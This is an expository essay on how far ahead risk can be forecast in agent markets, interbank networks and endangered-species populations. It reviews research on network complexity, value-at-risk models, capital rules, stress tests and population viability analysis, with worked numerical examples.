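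The operator could, in principle, estimate all three quantities in May's condition by changing one agent's price in a simulation, recording how strongly the others respond, and repeating this for enough agents. But an unstable system can still be predictable, just as anyone can predict that a pencil balanced on its point will fall. The condition also covers only small disturbances, so a market that satisfies it could still collapse after a large one. If a market fails the condition, that is a better reason to limit how strongly agents react to one another than to give up on a forecast.

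### Small errors about contracts

May also co-wrote *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (Battiston, 2016), which bears more directly on risk models. In its model, banks lend to one another and also invest in outside assets. A bank fails when its losses exceed its equity, which is its own money. If a borrower fails, the lender gets back only a fraction of the loan, called the recovery rate. The model gives an exact formula for the probability that all the banks fail together.

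An example with three identical banks and invented numbers shows how it works. Each bank's outside investments may gain or lose up to 1.25 times its equity. Every result in that range is equally likely, and each bank's result is independent of the others. A bank that loses nothing on its loans therefore has a 10% chance of failing. Each bank has also lent four times its equity to the other two. If they fail and it recovers 75% of the loans, it loses its entire equity and survives only if its investments make a profit, so its chance of failing is 50%. That chance is 34% if it recovers 85% of the loans and 66% if it recovers 65%.

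Only a lender's chance of failure depends on the recovery rate. In a star, one bank lends to the other two. In a chain, two of the three banks lend. In a ring, all three do, each to the next. The probability that all three banks fail is the product of their separate chances of failure.

| Recovery rate | Star | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.34% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 75% | 0.50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
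| 65% | 0.66% | 4.4% | 28.7% |

Suppose a regulator estimates the recovery rate at 75%, give or take ten percentage points. Across that range, the probability of a collapse stays below 1% in the star but could be anywhere from 4% to 29% in the ring. Battiston shows that, in general, sensitivity to the recovery rate depends on the ratio of a bank's lending to the largest loss it can make on its outside assets. Sensitivity grows with the first power of that ratio in the star, the square in the chain and the cube in the ring. FINEXUS attributes this to errors that multiply along chains of connected banks. Mistakes about who has lent to whom can have equally large effects.

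These formulas cover only three banks with independent shocks, and the study uses numerical calculations for larger networks. The result also depends on bankruptcies destroying value. If a bankruptcy only moved money between creditors, the network would affect who bore the losses but not their total. FINEXUS adds that the network's complexity would not matter if everyone could anticipate bankruptcy losses exactly. Both conditions seem unrealistic for banks. A marketplace that could reverse trades cheaply might come closer to meeting them.

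This result gives the most useful test of a risk model of any here, because the regulator can check whether plausible errors in the inputs would move the output past the break-even point. If the regulator would intervene only when the chance of a collapse exceeded 10%, it could safely decide not to intervene in the star without a more precise estimate of the recovery rate. For the ring, the same ten-point error makes the model useless for this decision until someone reduces the error.

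*Interconnectedness as a source of uncertainty in systemic risk* (Roukny, Battiston and Stiglitz, 2018) shows that a closed loop of lending, such as the ring, can have several consistent outcomes even when the regulator knows every contract. In the example with a 75% recovery rate, there is a 6.4% chance that every bank's investment does badly enough that the bank will fail if its borrower fails, but not otherwise. Whether all three banks then survive or all three fail depends on whether they all expect to be paid. The 12.5% in the table counts these cases as collapses. Counting them as survivals would give 6.1%, and the regulator cannot determine from the model which figure to use.

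Roukny and colleagues find that this gap between the best and worst cases is smaller in a ring than in a network where one bank at the center lends to and borrows from all the others, because that bank creates more loops. They also point out that the regulator's own actions can influence which outcome occurs. A promise to support the banks might bring about the good outcome, so the regulator can act usefully even without a reliable probability.

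### When the calculation is too hard

After a shock, a regulator wants to know which banks will fail and how much each can pay. What a bank can pay depends on what its debtors pay it, so the regulator has to find a set of payments that are consistent with one another. Economists call this clearing the network.

If the banks owe one another only fixed debts, the regulator can calculate their payments quickly. It assumes that every bank pays in full, finds the banks that could not, recalculates everyone's payments with those banks in default, and repeats until no more banks fail. Each round can only add failures, so a network of n banks needs at most n rounds. The method takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network. Speed matters because a stress test, which checks how banks would cope with bad economic scenarios, may repeat this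 calculation thousands of times. One European Central Bank exercise covered 144 banks, and trying every possible set of failures among them would mean more than 10⁴³ cases.

A credit default swap is a contract that pays its holder if a third party defaults. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *Finding Clearing Payments in Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps is PPAD-complete*, proved that these swaps make even approximate clearing much harder. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, is also PPAD-complete.

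Two banks are enough to show what goes wrong. Bank A owes its depositors $1 million, and its only asset is a swap that pays up to $1 million if Bank B defaults. Bank B also owes $1 million, and its only asset is a matching swap on Bank A. A perfectly safe insurer sold both swaps. If B pays its depositors a fraction b of what it owes, A's swap pays the missing part, so the fraction a that A can pay is

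a = 1 − b.

For the same reason, b = 1 − a. This is the same equation as a = 1 − b, so any two fractions that add up to 1 satisfy it. A might pay in full while B pays nothing, or the reverse, or each might pay half of what it owes. If a failing bank also loses half its assets to bankruptcy costs, only three outcomes remain: A pays in full and B pays nothing, B pays in full and A pays nothing, or each pays a third of what it owes. A faster computer would not help the regulator choose among them, since all three are correct solutions.

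The fast method for debts doesn't work here because one bank's failure can now rescue another. A later round may take banks off the list of failures, so the procedure might never finish. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) shows that with bankruptcy costs there may be no consistent outcome. Through a series of contracts, a bank can in effect hold insurance on itself. If the bank fails, the insurance saves it, but if it survives, the insurance pays nothing and it fails. Deciding whether a given network has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems that either all have fast general methods or all lack them. Even finding which banks fail, without the exact payments, is hard.

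Each bank in the example acts like an inverter in an electronic circuit, because it makes a low payment when the other bank makes a high one. In their proofs, Schuldenzucker and colleagues combine banks of this kind to imitate any circuit, so a fast method for clearing every network would also solve hard problems about circuits.

They also found that limiting the network to plain debts restores a fast method. So does a much milder ban on "naked" swaps, which are swaps whose holder does not also own a matching debt of the third party. A bank that holds both the debt and the swap loses as much on the debt in a default as it gains on the swap. No bank then profits from another's failure, a solution always exists, and a simple repeated calculation can approximate it in polynomial time. The ban would still change the market considerably. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite a New York insurance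 regulator who put the naked share of outstanding swaps at 80%.

*The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (Stiglitz, 2017), a talk with the same title as the 2016 study, proposes another restriction. Banks would trade through a well-funded clearing house, which absorbs the loss when a member fails. That should limit the spread of failures and make each bank easier to assess, but it would not make clearing tractable. The two-bank example has many outcomes even though its insurer never fails, and Schuldenzucker and colleagues found that the problem stays hard even if everyone ignores the risk that swap sellers will default.

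Even without swaps, it can be hard for a regulator to find the worst that could happen. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) considers firms that own shares in one another and suffer a sudden extra loss when they fail. A regulator with complete information can quickly count the failures from a known shock. But for some networks, no feasible stress test can even approximate the largest number of failures that a small shock could cause. Passing a hundred scenarios is therefore weak evidence that no bad scenario exists. The result doesn't give the probability of the bad scenario, which could be too rare to affect any decision.

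All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on *every* network, including networks designed to imitate a circuit. The banks in a particular country may form a network that an ordinary computer clears in seconds. A regulator can find out by trying, and can easily check a proposed solution even when finding one is hard. The result about naked swaps gives no numerical threshold, but it suggests checking whether any agent on the marketplace gains when another fails. If agents can bet on one another's defaults, the operator should expect difficulty predicting which agents would survive.

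### Undecidability and self-prediction

According to some arguments, no computation, however long, could answer certain questions about prediction. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Ganguly combines this result with chaos theory and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Ganguly concludes that no algorithmic agent can compute, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict.

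This adds little to the formula for the forecast horizon. Ganguly sketches a proof, claims no new bound for chaotic systems, and describes the link to errors in language models as illustrative rather than empirical. Even if the argument is sound, it rules out only a method that works in every environment, and the operator needs one that works for a single marketplace before a deadline. Wang's method avoids the difficulty by calculating a guaranteed horizon for a certain class of learned models and abstaining on the rest, which is probably all an operator should want from it.

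Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, and showing this requires no theorem about computers. If the operator publishes a forecast of whether an agent will sell, and the agent's program reads it and does the opposite, the forecast will be wrong either way. The operator could keep the forecast private, or could instead forecast the share of agents that will sell. If that share responds smoothly to the published number, some number will still be right after everyone has read it. These results don't give regulators a threshold to measure, and undecidability seems a poor reason to abandon a risk model.

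### Which quantities stay predictable

Accepting a rougher forecast of the same quantity extends the horizon only a little. Raising the tolerance Δ tenfold adds 2.3/λ, the same gain as measuring ten times more precisely. Forecasting a different quantity can extend the horizon far more because, in Wang's analysis, each quantity has its own rate of error growth. If the rate is positive, the horizon follows the logarithmic formula. If it is zero, the model's errors add up, so a flaw that adds 0.1% error an hour takes 100 hours to produce an error of 10%, compared with 6.7 hours when existing errors also double hourly. If it is negative, old errors fade and the total error levels off. Wang uses these differences to explain why astronomers can predict eclipses millennia ahead while weather forecasts last about two weeks.

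Wang tested the theory on simulated physical systems, and it may not carry over to markets unchanged. It still suggests how the operator should choose what to forecast. The total money in the agents' accounts is a good candidate, because trades only move money between accounts, while the price of a particular snowboard next Tuesday is a bad one. The operator can measure how quickly each quantity diverges between pairs of simulated runs, and may find that the quantity it needs for its decision diverges slowly.

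Mean-field methods, which replace individual agents with their average behaviour, sometimes work because an average over many agents can be predictable even when no single agent is. If 10,000 agents act independently, their average varies only a hundredth as much as one agent does. But a correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents raises that to about a tenth, and adding more agents hardly reduces it, because the variation they share does not cancel out. Agents built on the same few models have habits in common, so their average behaviour may be hard to predict too.

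An accurate average can also mislead. In *Systemic Risk in a Multilayer Financial Network*, Xi, Dou and Dang (2026) simulated banks and firms connected by several kinds of credit. In most runs, either the damage stayed limited or the whole system collapsed. When the average share of bankruptcies rose sharply, it was mainly because more runs ended in collapse. They therefore measured the likelihood of collapse separately.

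Suppose that 90% of runs end with 5% of firms bankrupt and the other 10% end with 85% bankrupt. The average is 13%, which matches neither group. For a decision like the trading cap, the operator can use the 10% chance of a collapse directly, if the simulation is good enough to estimate it. But a reserve sized for the average would be more than twice what the firms needed in most runs and less than a sixth of what they needed in the rest.

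## How financial risk models performed when tested against crises

Several crises have tested the risk models that banks have used for decades. Many of these models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a daily 99% VaR of $1 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. From 1996, international rules used VaR to set how much capital, meaning the owners' money, a bank needed against trading losses.

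### When standard methods disagree

Banks can't measure a portfolio's risk directly, so they estimate it from past prices. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared the six methods most common in the industry. The simplest takes value at risk (VaR) directly from the worst days on record. Two others calculate the typical daily price move, one weighting all past days equally and the other giving recent days more weight. Another two are versions of GARCH, a model in which a large move today makes a large move tomorrow more likely. The last fits a curve to only the most extreme losses.

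Danielsson and colleagues applied all six methods to 439 large American financial firms, using data from 1970 to 2012. For each day, they divided the highest forecast by the lowest. This "risk ratio" should be close to 1 if the methods are equally good. The mean was 2.26, the median of the stocks' maximum ratios was 7.62, and the highest ratio was 71.43. In a column for VoxEU, the same economists noted that the ratio often passed 10 in crises. One respectable model could then estimate a portfolio's risk at $1 and another at $10, and an analyst would have no way to choose between them.

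Most of the disagreement came in bursts, as the figures for the S&P 500 index of large American companies show.

| Period | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 1987 stock market crash | 9.52 |
| 1990–91 recession | 2.06 |
| 1998 crisis (Russia and the hedge fund LTCM) | 4.73 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 |
| 2007–09 recession and financial crisis | 6.74 |
| Average over all days, 1974–2012 | 1.76 |

An invented example shows how two of the methods can come apart. Suppose that the typical daily move in a portfolio's price has been 1% for 1,000 days. If moves follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the typical move, so both methods give $2.33 per $100. The price then falls 10% in a day. Equal weighting treats this as one day in a thousand, and its VaR rises only to $2.44. The method that favors recent days updates the variance, which is the square of the typical move, as follows:

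new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest move)²

This gives 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.94, and a VaR of $6.13. The ratio jumps from 1 to 2.5 overnight. Nobody can tell yet from the prices whether the fall was a one-off, in which case equal weighting will be more accurate, or the start of a crisis, in which case recent weighting will be.

### Disagreement as a trigger

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a change of policy. For example, a regulator could announce that banks must stop using their own models to set capital whenever the risk ratio passes 3. The risk ratio is an attractive candidate because a regulator can calculate it every day from market prices and see how much the models' forecasts differ without waiting for a crisis. The usual check on a VaR model is backtesting, which counts how often losses exceeded the forecast. According to Danielsson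 and colleagues, a typical rich country has a financial crisis only once in 43 years, so a backtest consists almost entirely of calm days.

The ratio's main flaw is that a low value is poor evidence of low risk, because the models can agree and all be wrong. In the example, the ratio was 1 just before a loss more than four times the VaR. For JP Morgan's shares, the six forecasts mostly agreed before the 2008 crisis and diverged sharply once it began, when the stock's daily volatility rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. Danielsson and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier agreement came from selection, because the industry might have dismissed any method that disagreed with the others in calm times.

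The ratio also rises late. The VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect, helped predict the S&P 500's risk ratio, but not the reverse. A regulator could use the ratio to decide when to stop trusting VaR figures, but would need another way to see a crisis coming, because by the time the ratio passed 3, it might be too late to start building reserves.

The ratio also ignores the bank's decision. Suppose a bank must reduce its holdings when VaR exceeds $5. Forecasts of $0.40 and $4 have a ratio of 10, but the bank can keep its holdings under either one. Forecasts of $4 and $6 have a ratio of only 1.5, but the bank must reduce its holdings under the second. A better trigger would be whether acceptable models give forecasts on opposite sides of the limit. The regulator would still have to fix the list of models in advance, because adding a model can raise the ratio but never lower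 it.

In 2013, regulators proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, and estimating it from overlapping ten-day periods. Danielsson and colleagues found that this made the models' estimates differ more. For a portfolio of the hundred largest financial firms, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest peaked at 62.81 in the 1987 crash under the proposed method, compared with 9.76 under VaR. They attribute the increase mainly to the overlapping periods, which count each extreme day up to ten times.

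### Simple capital rules against a model

Disagreement between models shows that some of them must be wrong, but a regulator also needs to know whether a simpler rule would do better. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, tested this for bank loans, in work that began as a Bank of England paper in 2014. They compared three international rules for the capital a bank must hold against loans to companies:

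- **Basel I**, from 1988, requires £8 for every £100 lent, whoever the borrower is.
- **The Basel II standardized rule** requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating.
- **The Basel II model-based rule** lets the bank estimate how likely borrowers in each grade are to default. A formula then sets the capital high enough that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years.

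Aikman and colleagues took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks, and drew blocks at random to build 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. They gave the bank a loan book like those of large British banks. Under the model-based rule, the bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, the shortest record the rule allowed.

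Losses exceeded the model-based capital about once in 100 years, ten times as often as designed. They never exceeded the capital required under either simple rule. This was partly because the model-based rule required only two-thirds as much capital on average. But when Aikman and colleagues rescaled the standardized rule to require the same average capital as the model, it still did better. The model did worse partly because after five calm years, the last crisis had dropped out of the record and the bank could run its capital down, sometimes just before the next crisis.

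For loans rated B, which are risky but not the worst, the model did worse than Basel I even though it required about 1.5 times as much capital. Losses exceeded the model-based capital about 50% more often, and the excess losses were four times as large. The model's requirements were high after each crisis, when the bank no longer needed the capital.

The ranking reversed for the worst-rated loans. Losses exceeded capital in about 6% of years under the model-based rule, compared with 19% under the standardized rule and 30% under Basel I. The model-based rule did better because it required two to three times as much capital. These loans default often enough that even a short record is useful, and a fixed £8 of capital is plainly too little.

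Two fixes improved the model. The first was to use about 20 years of data instead of five. Losses then exceeded capital about as rarely as intended, although a longer record would also make the bank slower to notice a permanent change. The second was to stop the bank from assuming a default rate below half the historical average. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated from AA to B, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardized rule. A regulator who has lost confidence in a model may therefore do better to limit how far the model can lower the capital requirement than to discard it.

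The simulation somewhat disadvantaged the model, because the main comparison almost entirely removed a small floor that the real rule contained. It also assumed that banks would not change their lending to exploit the rules. It compared ways of distributing capital among loans, but did not test whether the total was adequate. Aikman and colleagues stress that Basel I left the banking system dangerously short of capital before 2008.

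### Bias and variance

A rule that ignores the borrower can beat a model that studies the borrower because there are different ways for an estimate to be wrong. Aikman and colleagues use the standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates would change with a different sample of data. Noise is the error that no method can remove.

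Suppose that an average of 4% of a type of loan defaults each year, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. A bank that estimates this average from five independent years of data has no bias, but its estimate has a variance of 36/5, or 7.2. A regulator who always assumes 6% has no variance but a bias of two points, which gives a squared error of 4. The regulator's estimate therefore has a smaller expected squared error, even though it is always wrong. The bank's estimate becomes better only with more than nine years of data, and it needs more if bad years cluster, as they do in the bond record.

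A model with more parameters usually has less bias and more variance. Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with 30 noisy temperature readings scattered over a year in London, where the true temperatures follow a cubic curve. A more complicated curve fits the 30 readings better but predicts the rest of the year worse. Even a quadratic, which is too simple to match the true curve, predicts better than a polynomial of degree ten.

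The best-known estimate of how much data a complicated method can require comes from investment. In theory, an investor should choose a portfolio by estimating each asset's average return and risk, and how the assets move together. *Optimal versus naive diversification*, by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, tested 14 versions of this approach on seven datasets. None consistently beat the naive rule of putting an equal share into each asset. Using figures typical of the American stock market, the paper estimates that the optimizing methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Part of the reason is the number of correlations to estimate, which rises from 300 for 25 assets to 1,225 for 50.

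*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) replicated the study and found that equal weighting is still hard to beat. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou) lists several later attempts to overcome the problem. The 3,000-month figure does not apply directly to risk models, because an investor also has to estimate average returns, which is especially difficult. But it is a useful warning for anyone modelling a market of several thousand interacting agents, which has millions of pairs of agents.

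### Predicting which banks would fail

Aikman and colleagues also tested simple indicators against the real outcomes of 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting those that survived only through large government rescues. They asked which figures from 2006 would have distinguished these banks from the other 74.

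The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, was one of the best indicators of bank failure. A cutoff of 4.15% flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The more complex Basel I capital ratio, which gives less weight to assets that regulators consider safe, had a gap of only about 22 points.

They also built a "fast-and-frugal tree," a short series of yes-or-no questions. A bank with a leverage ratio below about 4.1% gets a red flag, whatever its other figures. The remaining banks face questions about the market value of their shares, their borrowing from other financial institutions, and their loans relative to deposits. The tree flagged 82% of the failures but also half of the survivors. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS on the first question because UBS had a leverage ratio of only 1.7%. It missed the American bank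 Wachovia, partly because none of the questions covered subprime mortgages.

These rates come from the same banks that Aikman and colleagues used to choose the cutoffs, so they are probably too favorable. For a fairer comparison, the researchers repeatedly fitted trees and a standard statistical regression to 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest. The two methods performed about equally well, and which one did slightly better depended on the indicators included. The result supports using simple methods because they are easier to explain and check, but it doesn't show that they are generally more accurate.

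The test also covered years when 36% of the banks failed. A bank flagged for low leverage in those years had about a 54% chance of failure. In a quiet year when only 1% of banks fail, a flag with the same error rates would mean about a 2% chance of failure, which could justify inspecting the bank but hardly closing it.

### Stress tests that missed the crisis

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wrote in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) that they knew of no stress test that had identified the growing danger before the 2008 crisis, even though stress tests might seem better suited to rare crises than VaR. A regulator can test a scenario, such as a deep recession, without estimating how likely it is. On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed within two months.

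Alfaro and Drehmann, in *Macro stress tests and crises*, checked whether the data available at the time would have allowed harsher scenarios. For each of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, they built a simple model of economic growth from earlier data and used its worst past forecasting error as the shock. In 67% of the crises, including all 11 that began in 2007 or 2008, the actual fall in growth was more severe than the one in the test.

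The tests worked better in economies that were already weak. They were severe enough in 64% of the crises that followed three years of low growth, but in only 17% of those that followed strong growth. In 28 of the 43 cases, the statistical relationships in the model also broke down around the time of the crisis. The model had a single variable, whereas a central bank's may have hundreds of equations. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that a larger model would do better, because all of its equations would have to remain valid during the crisis.

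More severe scenarios alone could not have fixed the problem. Borio and colleagues describe a test, starting in February 2007, of securities backed by pools of loans. They followed the common practice of treating these securities like company bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. For bonds that did not default, they assumed a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further in every rating category except AAA, because company bonds were the wrong comparison.

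Borio and colleagues also describe a "paradox of financial instability", in which the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. Before a crisis, credit is plentiful, profits are high and prices are unusually steady, so a stress test starts from excellent figures. A regulator who proposed a realistic scenario in 2006 would also probably not have been taken seriously. The gap between two important short-term interest rates had usually been 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but it passed 3 points during the crisis that followed.

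Borio and colleagues find that stress tests are much more useful once a crisis has started. The weak spots are visible by then, and officials mainly need to know how much capital to inject and which banks to close. In 2009, American regulators used a stress test to help decide how much capital to inject. The same kind of model can therefore be quite good for deciding how large a rescue should be, even if it is useless for deciding whether to prepare for a crisis.

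### Risk that comes from the response

Calm periods reveal little about crises partly because people behave differently once prices start to fall. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, argue that risk generated within financial markets does more damage to them than shocks from outside. They compare the usual risk model to roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel. Trading is closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do.

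Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently when crowds walked onto it on its opening day in June 2000. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they all fall into step is practically zero. But when the bridge moves slightly, everyone adjusts their balance at the same moment, which pushes the bridge further and makes them adjust again. With enough people, walking in step becomes almost certain. The engineers later found by experiment that the movement grew only slightly up to 156 people and then sharply with ten more. Endogenous risk can therefore sometimes be predicted. Once the engineers knew to look for the threshold, they could measure it and repeat the test with a different crowd.

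The stock market crash of October 1987 involved a similar feedback. Many funds used "portfolio insurance", a rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Funds that formally followed such rules held about $100 billion, only around 3% of the market. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, prices fell about 10%, and the rules required the funds to sell some $12 billion of shares. They had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend, so a large backlog of orders was waiting when the market opened on Monday, the day of the crash. The rule was reasonable for a fund trading alone, but there were not enough buyers for all the funds to follow it at once.

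VaR limits can have the same effect. Suppose the portfolio in the earlier example is worth $100 million and the bank's limit is a VaR of $2.33 million. After the 10% fall, the portfolio is worth $90 million. A bank that gives more weight to recent days now calculates a VaR of about $5.5 million and must sell about $52 million of its holdings to get back under the limit, while a bank that weights all days equally calculates about $2.2 million and can keep everything. If every bank favors recent days, they all have to sell more than half their holdings at once. Those sales push the price down further, which raises their VaR again and forces more sales.

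Disagreement between models makes risk harder to measure, but here it also protects the market because fewer banks have to sell at the same time. Regulators should therefore be careful about requiring every bank to use whichever model seems best. Danielsson argued on the blog Models and Risk in 2022 that uniform regulation makes systemic crises more likely. A trigger based on the risk ratio could have the same defect, because many banks might sell assets if they all had to increase their capital as soon as the ratio passed 3.

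Regulators have sometimes relaxed a rule to avoid forcing firms to sell assets in a falling market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British authorities suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks. The test required insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, and enforcing it might have made them sell shares.

### The case for the models

Much of this evidence concerns a task VaR was never meant to perform. Danielsson and colleagues accept that failure in a crisis may not matter much to a bank that uses the models to manage ordinary trading risk. Losses should exceed a daily 99% VaR two or three times a year, so a trading desk can soon find out whether the model is roughly right. Problems arise when regulators use the same figures to prepare for an event that happens once in several decades.

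Economists have also developed measures designed for crises. One of them, CoVaR, estimates the financial system's VaR when a particular bank is in distress. Its creators, Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, found that banks with similar VaRs could pose quite different risks to the system. When Danielsson and colleagues compared four firms, Goldman Sachs appeared to contribute the most risk, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that it did. Each bank's contribution also moved almost exactly in line with its VaR over time. Danielsson's team argues that a measure used to set policy should have to beat random noise by a wide margin, because mistakes in either direction are expensive.

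Slow-moving quantities look more promising than daily prices for predicting crises. Borio and colleagues report that banking crises have tended to begin near the peak of a long cycle in credit and property prices. Danielsson wrote in 2024 that only credit growth and low risk predict crises, and that market indicators such as the VIX merely move along with crises. A regulator could use rapid credit growth as a reason to prepare for a crisis, even without knowing when it would come.

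Banks can exploit simple rules. Basel I required the same £8 of capital for every £100 lent to a company, whether the company was safe or shaky, which encouraged banks to keep the riskier loans that paid more interest. The leverage ratio also predicted failure less well among American banks, which already faced a legal limit on leverage, possibly because an indicator loses some of its value once regulators enforce a limit on it.

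Aikman and colleagues reply that banks will try to game any rule, and that regulators can spot this more easily when the rule is simple. They recommend using a leverage limit alongside risk-based requirements, so that a bank can't satisfy the regulator by improving a single number. Gaming may be getting harder for regulators to counter. Danielsson warned in May 2025 that AI helps financial firms optimize against existing rules and can speed up crises, and suggested that authorities set up emergency facilities that start automatically.

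## How far ahead ecological risk can be forecast

A species goes extinct only once, so nobody can check an extinction forecast against earlier extinctions of the same species, the way a bank checks its VaR against last year's losses. Conservation biologists have made extinction forecasts for decades and have argued for almost as long about whether they are meaningful. Their main tool is population viability analysis (PVA), which simulates a population's future many times and counts how often it dies out or falls below a chosen size. The results can affect policy. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, can list a species as Vulnerable if a quantitative analysis puts its chance of extinction within 100 years at 10% or more.

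### Why the early estimates looked meaningless

Ludwig (1996), in *Uncertainty and the Assessment of Extinction Probabilities*, objected that simple simulations use a single set of parameters and ignore their uncertainty. Allowing for that uncertainty gave a much higher risk of collapse. Ludwig's 1999 paper, *Is it meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction?*, showed that models fitted poorly to short records have very wide confidence intervals, as Hakoyama (2025) recounts in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

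In 2000, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner traced the problem to the difficulty of estimating the growth rate. Populations grow and shrink by percentages, so ecologists work with the logarithm of population size. Suppose this logarithm changes by an average of μ each year, plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. After T years, chance alone gives the outcome a standard deviation of σ√T. The assessor also has to estimate μ, and an estimate from n years of data has a standard error of σ/√n. Over T years, that error grows to Tσ/√n, which is √(T/n) times the standard deviation from chance. In a 100-year forecast from 25 years of data, the error in estimating μ therefore adds twice as much uncertainty as chance does. Counting the animals more often hardly helps, because the estimate of μ depends only on the first count, the last count and the time between them.

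In one of Fieberg and Ellner's examples, the probability of a severe decline fell from 80% to 5% as the population's growth rate rose from −3% to +2% a year. A data set of moderate size often can't narrow the growth rate to a smaller range than that. They concluded that forecasts are reliable only for a period 10–20% as long as the monitoring record. A 100-year forecast would then need 500 to 1,000 years of monitoring, which no endangered species has.

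### Accurate on average

Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000), in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*, tested PVA on 21 animal populations with long enough records, mostly birds and mammals. They fitted models to the first half of each record using five common software packages, then compared the forecasts with the second half. Only one population had died out, so they tested forecasts of "quasi-extinction", a fall below a given size.

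The software calculated a size that each population had a 50% chance of falling below. If the forecasts were right, about 10.5 of the 21 populations should have fallen below their calculated size. Between 8 and 11 did, depending on the software package. For sizes that the populations had a 10% chance of falling below, the expected number was 2.1 and the actual number was between 1 and 4. Brook and colleagues concluded that PVA was accurate enough for classifying and managing endangered species.

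Ellner, Fieberg and Ludwig were among the critics who replied in 2002 that this test measured bias but not precision. They simulated populations whose true risks they knew, and fitted models to 12 years of data from each. The estimates for individual populations were often far too high or far too low, but these errors cancelled out, so the total number of declines matched the forecasts well, as it had for the real animals. With only 21 populations, the test was also too weak to detect even quite large errors.

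Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on who is using the forecast. A fund that supports hundreds of species could use unbiased forecasts to estimate how many it will lose, but a manager could not use them to decide which of two species to rescue. The close agreement between the five packages is not much reassurance either, since they all used the same data, and financial risk models also mostly agreed before the 2008 crisis.

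Coulson, Mace and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2001. They suspected that the 21 populations were a biased sample, and argued that PVA works only with extensive, reliable data and only if birth and death rates keep varying as before or change in ways that biologists can predict. Catastrophes probably caused many past extinctions, but estimates of their frequency are unreliable. Brook and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that a substantial change in birth and death rates would make the forecasts questionable.

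### Which forecasts can be precise

In 2007, Holmes, Sabo and colleagues argued in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting* that 20 to 30 years of data could give intervals much narrower than the full range from 0 to 100%. This seemed to contradict Fieberg and Ellner. In 2008, Ellner and Holmes wrote a joint paper, *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, which found that the old theory and the new results were consistent.

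If P is the estimated risk, the narrowest possible 95% interval runs between the two values of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) ± 1.96 √(T/n) ),

where Φ is the function that converts a number of standard deviations on a bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The formula assumes that the assessor knows σ exactly and that the counts contain no errors. It gives these intervals:

| Estimated risk | Forecast a tenth as long as the record | Forecast as long as the record | Forecast five times as long |
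|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% to 73% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 3% to 25% | 0.1% to 75% | 0% to 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0% to 0.002% | 0% to 0.3% | 0% to 36% |

Risk estimates in the middle of the range are almost worthless unless the record is much longer than the forecast, as Fieberg and Ellner had warned. Estimates near 0 or 1 are far more reliable. Holmes and colleagues had found narrow intervals because they studied vertebrates of conservation concern whose growth rates were unusually steady, with a median σ (the variability of growth) of 0.08. When σ is small, few combinations of date and population size give a risk in the middle of the range. Studies that found intervals too wide to be useful had typically used σ values between 0.3 and 0.7.

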